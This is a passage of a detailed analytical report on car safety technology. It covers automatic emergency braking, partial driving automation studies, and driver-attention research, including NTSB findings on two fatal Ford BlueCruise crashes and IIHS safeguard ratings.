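The error would grow with the increase in hits from behind. If AEB made those hits 10% more common, the measured crash ratio of 0.509 would have to be corrected to 0.509 × 1.10 = 0.56, so AEB would prevent 44% of front-to-rear crashes instead of 49%. Cars that without AEB would have run into 100 vehicles and been hit from behind 100 times would then avoid 44 crashes and suffer 10 extra ones. If the increase were 30%, as Evans estimated with wide uncertainty for anti-lock brakes on wet roads, they would avoid 34 crashes and suffer 30 extra ones, a net reduction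 of only 4.

An increase that large seems unlikely. To support its choice, PARTS cites comparisons based on individual vehicles' mileage, which do not need a control crash. But the injury study did not directly measure how often cars were hit from behind, and in November 2026 NHTSA was still asking for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. Some harm may therefore have shifted to crashes in which the car is hit from behind, but the amount is unknown.

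### Are the sensors to blame for repair bills?

AEB could also shift costs from crashes to repairs, because a bumper may now contain a radar unit as well as plastic and foam. Kelley Blue Book's *What’s Making Car Repair So Expensive* cites a study by AAA, the American motoring organization, which found that driver assistance components add as much as 37.6% to the cost of a repair after a crash. Replacing those components after a minor front collision cost $1,540 on average.

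In *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* (IIHS, August 2026), Moore accepts that sensors make a given crash more expensive to repair but argues that they explain only part of the higher average repair cost. Moore used an HLDI comparison of 2017–22 models that were identical except for a bundle of driver assistance features.

| Change with the bundle | Damage to the insured car | Damage to the other vehicle |
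|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a claim | about +10% | +15% |
| Number of claims | about −10% | almost −40% |
| Total cost of claims | about −5% | almost −30% |

Moore's argument relies on the second column. The bundle is on the insured car, and there is no reason to expect more sensors than usual on the vehicle it hits. Yet the average cost of repairing that other vehicle rose by even more. The likely reason is that the features prevent many cheap, low-speed bumps, so the remaining crashes are more severe on average. Larger vehicles, complex headlights and newer types of engine have also raised repair costs.

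The cost of an individual repair has risen, but the total cost of crash damage appears to have fallen. The saving on the insured car is small and sensitive to rounding. Moore reports a fall of 5%, while the rounded figures in the table give about 1% (1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99). The saving on other people's vehicles is much more certain. All these figures are for the whole bundle, not for AEB alone.

Repairs can also leave the features working badly. IIHS's *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* reports a survey of owners who had these features repaired. About two-thirds of those whose repairs involved a windshield replacement had problems with the technology afterward, as did nearly three-quarters of those whose repairs were for crash damage. A badly aimed camera could weaken AEB for years, though the survey did not measure whether such cars crashed more.

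### The American rule

Most new American cars have AEB because of a voluntary agreement. Twenty carmakers pledged to fit it to at least 95% of their lighter vehicles, and all had done so by 2023. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (IIHS, 2026) reports that they had completed the last stage, for vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, by December 2026. Drivers generally leave AEB on. Mueller cites a 2023 check of more than 2,000 vehicles at dealerships, which found it active in 93% of them. Cars with partial automation usually have AEB too, so any safety benefit from steering assistance has to be in addition to the benefit from AEB.

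The federal rule, FMVSS 127, demands much more than the pledge. Congress ordered a standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024 for new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, and detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA estimates the standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

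Carmakers sued in January 2025, calling the standard "practically impossible with available technology" (Carrier Management, 2025). The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes the change, which is still a proposal open for public comment despite the title. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final version.

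NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, justified the delay by saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". This is compatible with the gains PARTS measured, because AEB can prevent half of all rear-end crashes, most of which injure nobody, and still fail a test that requires no contact at 62 mph. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026), called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group also found the decision confusing, since the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking.

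Waiting would mainly harm the people whom present systems protect least, such as pedestrians at night. The lost benefit would probably be less than two full years of the estimated benefit at first, because new cars replace old ones slowly and carmakers may improve their systems before the deadline. Neither date affects the heavy-duty pickups in the October tests, which weigh more than 10,000 pounds when fully loaded and fall outside both the rule and the voluntary pledge.

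## BMW and Nissan: what steering assistance added to crash avoidance

Partial automation adds lane centering to adaptive cruise control (ACC). Cars that have it usually also have crash avoidance features, including AEB and lane departure prevention, which steers briefly when the car drifts out of its lane. To find out what partial automation adds, researchers have to compare these cars with others that have only the crash avoidance features. Studies have made this comparison for BMW, Nissan and Cadillac models. None found a benefit that clearly came from partial automation, but none could have detected a small one.

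### A small target

There are good reasons to expect partial automation to add some benefit. Crash avoidance features act at the last moment, which is sometimes too late. AEB has trouble at high speed and with motorcycles and trucks, and lane departure prevention may not have time to work if a barrier or tree is close to the road. Partial automation works continuously, so it could keep a car out of these situations. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites a field study of Cadillac drivers in which hard braking was less common with partial automation on than with ACC alone or no assistance in similar conditions. But hard braking is only a rough guide to crashes, and partial automation may fail to detect the same motorcycles as AEB because it relies on much the same sensors.

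Partial automation could prevent only a small number of crashes, because most systems are meant for motorways. In 2021, American interstates carried 26% of all miles driven but had only 10% of crashes. The types of crash that partial automation might prevent, rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on interstates, made up 6% of police-reported crashes. Automatic emergency braking already prevents about half of rear-end crashes.

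The system also has to be on to prevent a crash. Cicchino cites a trial of Volvo's system in which drivers used it for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. Individual drivers' use ranged from 0.2% to 65%. In a study of Super Cruise, GM's hands-free system, the owners of 28% of the cars never used it. Drivers also use these systems less on curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road.

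If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles, and it prevented a fifth of the relevant crashes while it was on, total crashes would fall by 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6%.

### Insurance claims

HLDI published studies of Nissan and BMW cars in 2021. The most useful figures are for property damage liability claims, which cover damage the insured car does to other vehicles and property, such as when it rear-ends another car.

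The Nissan study covered Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019. According to IIHS's summary, Rogues with forward collision warning and AEB had 8% fewer of these claims than Rogues without them. Neither ACC nor ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, reduced claims further.

HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) compared insurance claims for cars with each optional package with claims for cars of the same series and model year that had none of the packages. BMW identified which cars had each package. The study adjusted for the driver's age, sex and marital status, the state, and other factors.

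| BMW and Mini package | Property damage claims | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Collision and lane departure warnings | +2.7% | −4.7% to +10.7% |
| The same, plus AEB | −12.8% | −15.8% to −9.6% |
| The same, plus ACC | −24.7% | −34.8% to −13.0% |
| The same, plus lane centering and front cross-traffic alert | −25.0% | −28.8% to −21.0% |

At face value, ACC nearly doubled the benefit of AEB, and lane centering added nothing. Neither conclusion is secure.

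Cicchino found that BMW's AEB was better on cars that also had ACC, where it combined radar with a camera and worked over a wider range of speeds. On some models, AEB worked only up to 35 mph without ACC but at all speeds with it. Cars in the third row of the table therefore had better AEB as well as ACC, and HLDI's data cannot separate their effects. Better AEB could account for some or all of the difference between 13% and 25%. Some of the difference may also be due to the buyers, since people who pay extra for these packages may drive differently in ways that HLDI could not adjust for.

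The result for lane centering does not have this problem, because cars in both of the last two rows had ACC. But the ACC package without lane centering made up less than 1% of the insured vehicle years in the study. A rough calculation from HLDI's margins of error, treating the two estimates as independent, puts the effect of lane centering anywhere from about 15% fewer claims to 16% more. A realistic effect would be much smaller, because the system was off in most of the crashes that led to claims.

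HLDI's study of 2015–23 Mazdas has the same bundling problem. The fullest bundle included both ACC and more advanced versions of the features in the smaller bundles (Claims Journal's *HLDI*, 2026), so nobody can tell how much ACC contributed.

### The Nissan Rogue's 62%

A benefit on motorways could be hard to detect in insurance data, which include thousands of parking-lot claims. Cicchino, who leads research at IIHS, looked for one in 2013–2022 police reports from 17 states, covering the same BMW and Nissan models.

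The study counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent. These were rear-end crashes in which the car hit the vehicle ahead, and lane-departure crashes in which it ran off the road or sideswiped a vehicle traveling in the same direction. Cicchino excluded lane departures by cars that were turning, merging or changing lanes on purpose. The main analysis included only motorway crashes, which Cicchino identified from map coordinates where possible.

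Exposure came from odometer readings, collected at inspections, services and sales. The regression had roughly this form:

**log(expected crashes) = log(miles driven) + *b* × (1 if the car has the system, 0 if not) + adjustments**

The adjustments covered state, model year, and the driver's age and sex. For the BMWs, they also covered the model and some headlight features. Raising *e* to the power *b* gives the ratio of the two crash rates, so a ratio of 0.38 means 62% fewer crashes per mile.

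That ratio compares rear-end crashes in Rogues with ProPILOT Assist to those in Rogues with no front crash prevention. Most of the reduction came from AEB, since Rogues with AEB alone had 49% fewer crashes and those with AEB and ACC had 54% fewer. ProPILOT Assist was associated with a further 26% reduction compared with AEB alone. This would still be a large benefit, and HLDI's claims study had not found it.

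To check whether ProPILOT Assist caused the reduction in crashes, Cicchino repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers seldom use partial automation on these roads, and below 37 mph ProPILOT's lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle. If the system were preventing the crashes, the reduction should have mostly disappeared on these roads.

| Rogues with ProPILOT Assist | Motorways | Roads of 35 mph or less |
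|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes, compared with AEB alone | −26% (−45% to 0%) | −43% (−59% to −20%) |
| Lane departures, compared with lane departure prevention alone | −25% (−44% to 0%) | −31% (−49% to −7%) |

Instead, the reductions were at least as large on the slow roads as on motorways. Something else about these cars or their owners must have lowered the crash rate on the slow roads, and it could have done the same on motorways. Cicchino concluded that there was still no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

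Better headlights are one likely cause. Rogues of those years came with headlights that IIHS rated poor unless the buyer chose a more expensive package, and according to Nissan's marketing materials, cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. On motorways, lane departures fell more in the dark, by 43%, than in daylight, which fits this explanation. But other IIHS research found that headlights with the better rating cut single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%. Headlights are also less likely to explain the fall in rear-end crashes, since a driver can see the taillights of the car ahead. The owners' driving habits may explain some of the rest.

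The slow-road test also has a weakness. The odometer readings gave total miles, not miles on each type of road, and people who drive a lot on motorways have more reason to buy ProPILOT Assist. Suppose, as an invented example, that its owners drove 60% of their miles on motorways and the rest on slow roads, while other Rogue owners split their miles evenly. Correcting for this would change the reduction in rear-end crashes from 26% to 38% on motorways and from 43% to 29% on slow roads. The motorway reduction would then be larger, as one would expect if the system worked, but a 29% reduction would remain on roads where the system was rarely on. The test shows that Nissan's figures cannot serve as evidence of a benefit, but it does not show that ProPILOT Assist had no effect.

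For the BMWs, Cicchino left out rear-end crashes because the cars' automatic emergency braking differed. Cars with partial automation had 11% fewer lane departures on motorways than cars with lane departure prevention alone, but the margin of error ran from 32% fewer to 17% more.

Both sets of cars had early systems that the companies have since replaced, and Cicchino did not know how often drivers used the systems or whether the systems were on during any crash. The numbers were also small. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had only 69 motorway lane departures in the whole study.

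IIHS's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats", meaning it is a convenience and not a safety technology. The comparison is reasonable given that partial automation has no proven safety benefit, but unlike power windows, it can lead drivers to stop watching the road. Cicchino warned that it could increase crash risk if carmakers do not build in safeguards against misuse.

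### Eighteen crashes with Super Cruise

A comparison of Cadillacs avoided the main problem with the BMW data. *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared cars that had Super Cruise with cars that did not but had the same advanced AEB, lane departure prevention and lane change warnings. Researchers from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and GM did the study, and GM paid for it.

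Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads, mostly motorways, while a camera checks that they are looking ahead. The study matched GM's records with police reports from 12 states and found 2,351 crashes. Only 276 were relevant crashes on roads where Super Cruise works, and 18 of those involved a car that had it.

In 11 of the 18 crashes, the Super Cruise car ran into the vehicle ahead, sideswiped another or left the road. For eight of these crashes, GM had a record of whether the system was on. It was on at or near the time of one, a rear-end crash, though the data did not show whether it played any part. Drivers used Super Cruise for about 18% of their motorway driving, so if it made no difference, one would expect it to have been on in one or two of the eight crashes.

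Leslie and colleagues also used the control-crash method, with cars hit from behind on the same roads as the control. Cars with Super Cruise had 40% lower odds of running into the vehicle ahead and 85% higher odds of sideswiping another vehicle. If both figures were reliable, this would look like harm moving from one type of crash to another. But the margins of error were very wide, from 89% lower to 221% higher for rear-end crashes and from 37% lower to 444% higher for sideswipes. Cars with Super Cruise also seemed to have more sideswipes on roads where the system does not work, so the system probably did not cause the difference.

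The most useful part of the study may be its estimate of how many crashes researchers would need to detect a benefit. If Super Cruise prevented 20% of relevant crashes while it was on, and drivers used it for 20% of their miles on suitable roads, relevant crashes among all cars with the system would fall by 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Detecting a change that small would take data on thousands of crashes. The table shows how many relevant crashes a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

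| Share of miles with the system on | Reduction visible in the data | Crashes needed if a quarter of cars have it | Crashes needed if half of cars have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 14,542 | 4,951 |
| 40% | 8% | 3,584 | 1,251 |
| 100% | 20% | 562 | 201 |

Leslie and colleagues could test at most 73 relevant crashes in any one group, and one of those 73 involved a car with Super Cruise. They said their result was not proof of "no effect".

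### Newer and larger studies

The PARTS injury study came much closer to the sample size needed. It included 16,570 cars from model years 2015 to 2023 that had lane centering and had run off the road in single-vehicle crashes. PARTS compared three groups of cars with cars that had no lane assistance.

| Reduction in road-departure crashes | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning only | 2% (not significant) | 5% (not significant) |
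| Warning and lane departure prevention | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Warning, prevention and lane centering | 4.4% | 10.6% |

Cars with lane centering also had 12% fewer fatal or serious crashes of this type, the only significant reduction PARTS found at that severity. PARTS described the benefit as largest and most consistent for cars with all three features. This is the best evidence so far for lane centering, but it is weak. The margin of error for the 12% ran from 0.9% to 21.2%, and for all crashes the cars with lane centering did slightly worse than those without it. The differences between the last two rows are well within the margins of error.

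Only some of the cars with lane centering had a complete partial automation system. The study also included every type of road, and many cars run off the road in rural areas, where drivers may seldom use lane centering. Fleet vehicles benefited notably less than privately bought ones from all three combinations. PARTS did not explain this difference, though fleet drivers may use the features less.

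A later PARTS analysis, from August 2026, looked at where lane assistance might need improvement. Among 78,607 road-departure crashes, cars with all three features were overrepresented in those with drivers 65 or older and in those on roads with three lanes or with five or more. The features may work less well in those conditions, or their owners may be older and drive more on wide roads. The analysis did not measure effectiveness, so it does not show that lane centering made such crashes more common.

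Data on GM's newer cars show the effects of crash avoidance features more clearly. UMTRI (2026) matched about 12 million GM vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 with police reports from 18 states. AEB cut rear-end crashes with injuries by 57%, while lane departure prevention cut single-vehicle road departures with injuries by 14%. UMTRI's summary gives no estimate for Super Cruise, but the two figures suggest that continuous steering has the most room to help with road departures, since lane departure prevention doesn't prevent most of them.

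### No effect, or too little data?

The PARTS results give a rough range for the effect of adding lane centering to lane departure prevention. If we treat the last two rows of the table above as independent estimates, the effect on the number of road-departure crashes was between a 3% fall and a 5% rise. Differences between the car models could bias this estimate, but it makes a large change in the total unlikely.

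This evidence reveals much less about what happens while the system is on. If drivers had lane centering on for a tenth of the driving in which these crashes could occur, a 3% fall in the total would mean a 30% fall during use, and a 5% rise would mean a 50% increase. We therefore cannot tell from the available data whether the system is very useful or dangerous when it is on. The data show that lane centering has made little difference to how often cars equipped with it crash, largely because drivers use it for a small part of their driving.

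If researchers had records of when the system was on, they could compare crashes per mile with and without it on the same roads, which would require hundreds of crashes instead of thousands. GM's cars already transmit such records. *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, used them to study 5,829 Super Cruise cars from model year 2021. The comparison would still have to account for traffic, because drivers tend to turn Super Cruise on when it is light.

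## Driver attention when the car steers: field studies and the Ford BlueCruise crashes

Researchers have also studied drivers directly to find out whether they keep watching the road when the car steers. There were reasons to expect that drivers might stop watching long before cars could steer themselves.

### Why drivers may supervise a better system less well

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who then has to watch the automation and take over if it goes wrong. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants where operators monitor automatic controls.

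Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is also harder than ordinary control. The operator's skills have faded from lack of practice, something has probably already gone wrong, and the operator has no feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. A driver whose car fails to slow for a stopped truck may have a few seconds. Bainbridge thought failures that fast required a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

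Bainbridge also wrote that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. This leads to a prediction about cars:

**Crashes per mile = failures per mile × chance that the driver misses one**

A failure here is any situation in which the car would crash if the driver did nothing. The numbers below are invented.

| System | Failures per million miles | Share the driver misses | Crashes per million miles |
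|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Improved | 100 | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Nearly perfect | 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |

The improved system fails a tenth as often as the early one, but its driver is 20 times as likely to miss a failure, so crashes double. Crashes would have stayed level if the driver had missed 1 in 100 failures. This effect has a limit, because a system that fails once per million miles cannot crash more often than that, even if the driver misses every failure. The prediction therefore matters most for systems that rarely fail but still fail too often to go unsupervised.

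Some laboratory work supports the idea that people are more likely to miss rare events. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites two experiments with short clips of road scenes. In one, half the clips contained a hazard, and younger participants needed about a quarter of a second to detect hazards with 80% accuracy, while older ones needed nearly half a second. In the other, only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and participants missed 57% of the hazards. The comparison is loose because these were separate experiments, and the participants were not supervising a car.

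### A month with Volvo's and Tesla's systems

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two field studies it ran with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's partial automation system, Pilot Assist, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers compared how often people did things that took their eyes and hands away from driving, such as eating, grooming themselves or using electronics, when they drove on highways with and without the system.

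Volvo updated the software twice during the three-year study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The first drove before either update, the second after an update to the lane centering, and the third after a further update to the attention reminders. All three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist on than with it off, whether they used it a lot or hardly at all. In the first two groups, distraction with the system on increased in the second half of the month. It did not increase in the third group, but those drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month.

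The later groups had better lane centering, but the researchers also changed their recruitment before the last group, enrolling only people who drove a lot on highways. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said the team could not be sure that the software caused the differences between groups, so the updates are a weak test of Bainbridge's prediction. Drivers also chose when to turn Pilot Assist on. If they chose easy stretches of road, where they might have picked up a phone anyway, comparing driving with and without the system overstates how much distraction it caused.

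The Tesla study examined attention reminders more closely. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected too little force, the car displayed a reminder, then a series of stronger alerts. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

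The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They had at least one hand on the wheel in about half of these cases but apparently weren't moving it enough. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while escalations fell by 64%, so drivers were responding better by the sensor's measure. But around the time of each alert, they more often looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did things unrelated to driving. They had learned how to meet the sensor's requirements, much as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without noticing the numbers.

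The effect on safety is uncertain. Other research has found that longer lapses of attention carry a greater crash risk, so interrupting them early should help. But IIHS points out that if the lapses become frequent enough, the short periods of attention between them may be of little use. Neither study was designed to measure crashes, and their 43 drivers in total were too few to do so.

### Letting the driver share the steering

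Partial automation may also discourage drivers from intervening. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used one of four systems. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist let the driver adjust the car's position in the lane without switching off lane centering, while GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot switch it off when the driver turns the wheel.

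The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's position in a car of their own make. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. In a third, the pickup and trailer had been weaving.

| Owners with shared steering, compared with the others | Clear road | Steady pickup | Weaving pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would steer to one side of the lane | 36% more likely | 26% more likely | 29% more likely |
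| Would keep both hands off the wheel | Similar | 40% less likely | 48% less likely |

Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggested that drivers hesitate to steer if they will have to reactivate the system each time. Each side of the comparison included a hands-free system (Ford's and GM's) and one that requires hands on the wheel (Nissan's and Tesla's), so hands-free driving alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But people who buy a Ford or a Nissan may differ from those who buy a Tesla, and the survey recorded what owners said they would do rather than what they did.

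Most owners believed their system allowed shared steering, including many whose system did not. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists, in which 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading safety problem and two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems could do. The brake maker Brembo paid for the survey, which measured opinion and not crashes.

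### San Antonio and Philadelphia

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise's hands-free mode hit stationary cars eight days apart, killing three people. The mode works at up to 80 mph on certain mapped highways. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head, and the car alerts drivers who look away for five seconds.

| | San Antonio, February 24 | Philadelphia, March 3 |
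|---|---|---|
| Time | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed and limit | 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone |
| Lighting at the crash site | Good | Poor |
| Time with a clear line of sight | About 12 seconds | At most about 5 seconds |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 seconds | Mostly on the center screen | Toward the windshield |
| Last distraction alert before impact | 8 seconds | 26 seconds |
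| Braking or evasive steering | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the center screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time and glanced briefly at the road three times. NTSB gives the total time spent looking at the road as no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

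The stopped Honda was in the center lane, and at least some of its rear lights were probably on. The NTSB could not determine why the car had stopped, but its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for intoxication. Another motorist, several seconds ahead of the Ford, saw the Honda in time to change lanes.

The Ford alerted its driver 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each time after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds. It gave no alert in the last five seconds, when the software classified the driver as attentive with medium to high confidence. A 0.2-second glance at the road reset the alert timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat, keeping their eyes off the road 96% of the time without triggering an alert. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 530 feet each time the driver looked away.

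NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that suggests why such glances matter. The hazards appeared when drivers looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds before a collision would occur. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond, and none crashed. After looking away for more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond and crashed more often.

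In the Philadelphia crash, by contrast, the camera recorded the driver's gaze as directed at the windshield for the full five seconds, and the software classified the driver as attentive with high confidence. But a still image from two seconds before impact shows an object resembling a phone in the driver's left hand, above the steering wheel. The software could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at an object held in the same line of sight.

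The driver had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, above Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, and a blood test detected THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. Prosecutors later charged the driver with DUI homicide, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday. The two people who died were the driver of a disabled Toyota Prius and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra who had stopped to help.

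### Why neither car braked

Both cars had automatic emergency braking (AEB) switched on. AEB combines camera and radar data and brakes only when the software assigns high confidence to a hazard ahead. In Philadelphia, the Ford's software detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence of zero on a scale of zero to five, and AEB required a five. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the NTSB could not tell whether the driver received it. A car ahead, which had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash, may have blocked the driver's view of them.

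In San Antonio, the computer that should have stored the sensor data saved nothing from the crash, possibly because it lost power, so investigators don't know whether the sensors detected the Honda. Ford told NTSB that it would not expect current AEB systems based on cameras and radar to respond to a stationary car when approaching it at high speed in conditions like these.

BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control was unlikely to help either. Ford programmed it not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, according to the NTSB, or at 62 mph or more, according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). Ford wanted to avoid needless sudden braking, because the sensors can mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car at long range. The owner's manual warned about the limits of cruise control but did not mention this one. BlueCruise could therefore drive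 hands-free at speeds where its cruise control would not slow for a stopped car, and the driver had no easy way to know this.

This explains why a Ford spokesperson could correctly say, in a statement quoted by KVIA, that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise." In Bainbridge's terms, the driver was there to handle what the designers had not automated, so the driver could be needed even when no equipment had failed.

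Speed made the Philadelphia crash harder to avoid. At 45 mph, the driver could have had nearly eight seconds of clear view instead of five, and the restriction on cruise control would not have applied. Ford offered cruise control that follows speed limits, but drivers did not have to use it with BlueCruise. Even with it on, they could choose a speed up to 20 mph above the detected limit. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph. If the camera had read the 45 mph signs, the maximum would have been 65 mph. Ford's records do not show whether the feature was on.

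NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. The evidence is stronger for the San Antonio crash, where the driver was sober, knew the system and kept looking at the screen despite two alerts. For the Philadelphia crash, NTSB never interviewed the driver or examined the phone, and alcohol alone could explain the failure to react. A drunk driver in an ordinary car might also have hit the Elantra, although it would have been harder to steer by hand while holding a phone in front of the wheel.

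### How common are such crashes?

The two crashes show how inattention and a gap in the system can combine, but they do not give a crash rate. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford drivers passed 1 billion hands-free miles in fall 2026. By December 2025, Ford had told NHTSA of three fatal crashes involving its partial automation systems. Dividing the crashes by the miles gives 0.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, but the two figures cover different periods, and the crash reports can include driving with hands on the wheel.

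Ford may also not know about every crash. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from NTSB. Ford reported 35 crashes under the Standing General Order from July 2021 to December 2025. It listed the car's own data transmissions as a source for only two of them, and the driver had also reported one of those. NTSB wants NHTSA to require that cars with partial automation notify their makers of serious crashes and record what the system was doing.

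NHTSA opened its investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can include vehicle tests. The investigation covers about 129,000 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. NHTSA also examined reports about other Fords with partial automation, bringing the total to 32 crashes and 2,004 complaints that did not involve a crash.

Besides the two fatal crashes, NHTSA found four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Two involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and two involved other models with Ford's hands-on system. Many owners also complained that cruise control had failed to slow for a vehicle ahead, so they had to brake hard or the car's emergency system had to intervene to prevent a crash. Their surprise suggests they did not understand the system's limits. The agency planned to test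 whether drivers can respond when the system reaches those limits. ArcaMax reported that the investigation was continuing after NTSB announced its findings in March 2026.

### Do eye tracking, alerts and lockouts work?

In March 2024, IIHS began rating the safeguards that carmakers build into partial automation. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems. Only Teammate on the Lexus LS was rated acceptable. Systems on the GMC Sierra and Nissan Ariya were rated marginal, and the other 11 were rated poor. The two Tesla systems ran software from before the company's December 2023 recall.

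| Safeguard | What IIHS looked for | Systems meeting every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detects when the driver's eyes are off the road or hands are not ready | 0 of 14 |
| Attention reminders | Two types of alert within 10 seconds, then a third or emergency slowing within 20 | 4 of 14 |
| Emergency procedures | Slows the car within 35 seconds, calls for help and locks the driver out | 1 of 14 |
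| Safety features | Works only with seat belts, AEB and lane departure prevention in use | 3 of 14 |

IIHS also checks whether a system lets drivers steer along with it and leaves decisions such as lane changes to them. It expected rapid improvement, since in each category at least one system did well and some fixes might need only new software. But IIHS's *News releases* lists no second round of safeguard ratings through May 2026.

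The Mach-E's overall rating was poor, although Ford's systems came close to meeting all the monitoring requirements and met every requirement for attention reminders. They lost points elsewhere, for example because BlueCruise can run with AEB switched off, though this made no difference in the two fatal crashes. The monitoring tests also found that Ford's systems failed to detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else, a weakness that mattered in Philadelphia.

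The San Antonio crash exposed a different weakness, because the driver kept glancing up just long enough to reset the timer. IIHS's reminder test measures how a system responds when a driver stays disengaged, so a system can pass it and still allow dangerous patterns of distraction. NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring add up short distractions over time and recognize when drivers are looking at a phone held up in their view of the road.

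The time limits also matter, because at 75 mph a car travels about 1,100 feet in 10 seconds and nearly three-quarters of a mile in 35. Emergency slowing can help if a driver has fallen asleep or collapsed, but it may come far too late for a driver who looks away as a stopped car comes into view. Shorter limits would help in more of these cases, but they would also trigger more alerts for harmless glances, and drivers might learn to ignore the alerts.

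There is good evidence that escalating alerts change what drivers do, but much less that they make people watch the road. Tesla drivers usually responded within seconds, and escalations fell over the month. The last group of Volvo drivers, who had the updated reminders, were still distracted more than 30% of the time. One Tesla driver was locked out a dozen times in a month, so lockouts do not deter everyone. IIHS's ratings measure how a system responds in a test, and these studies do not show whether cars with better-rated safeguards crash less.

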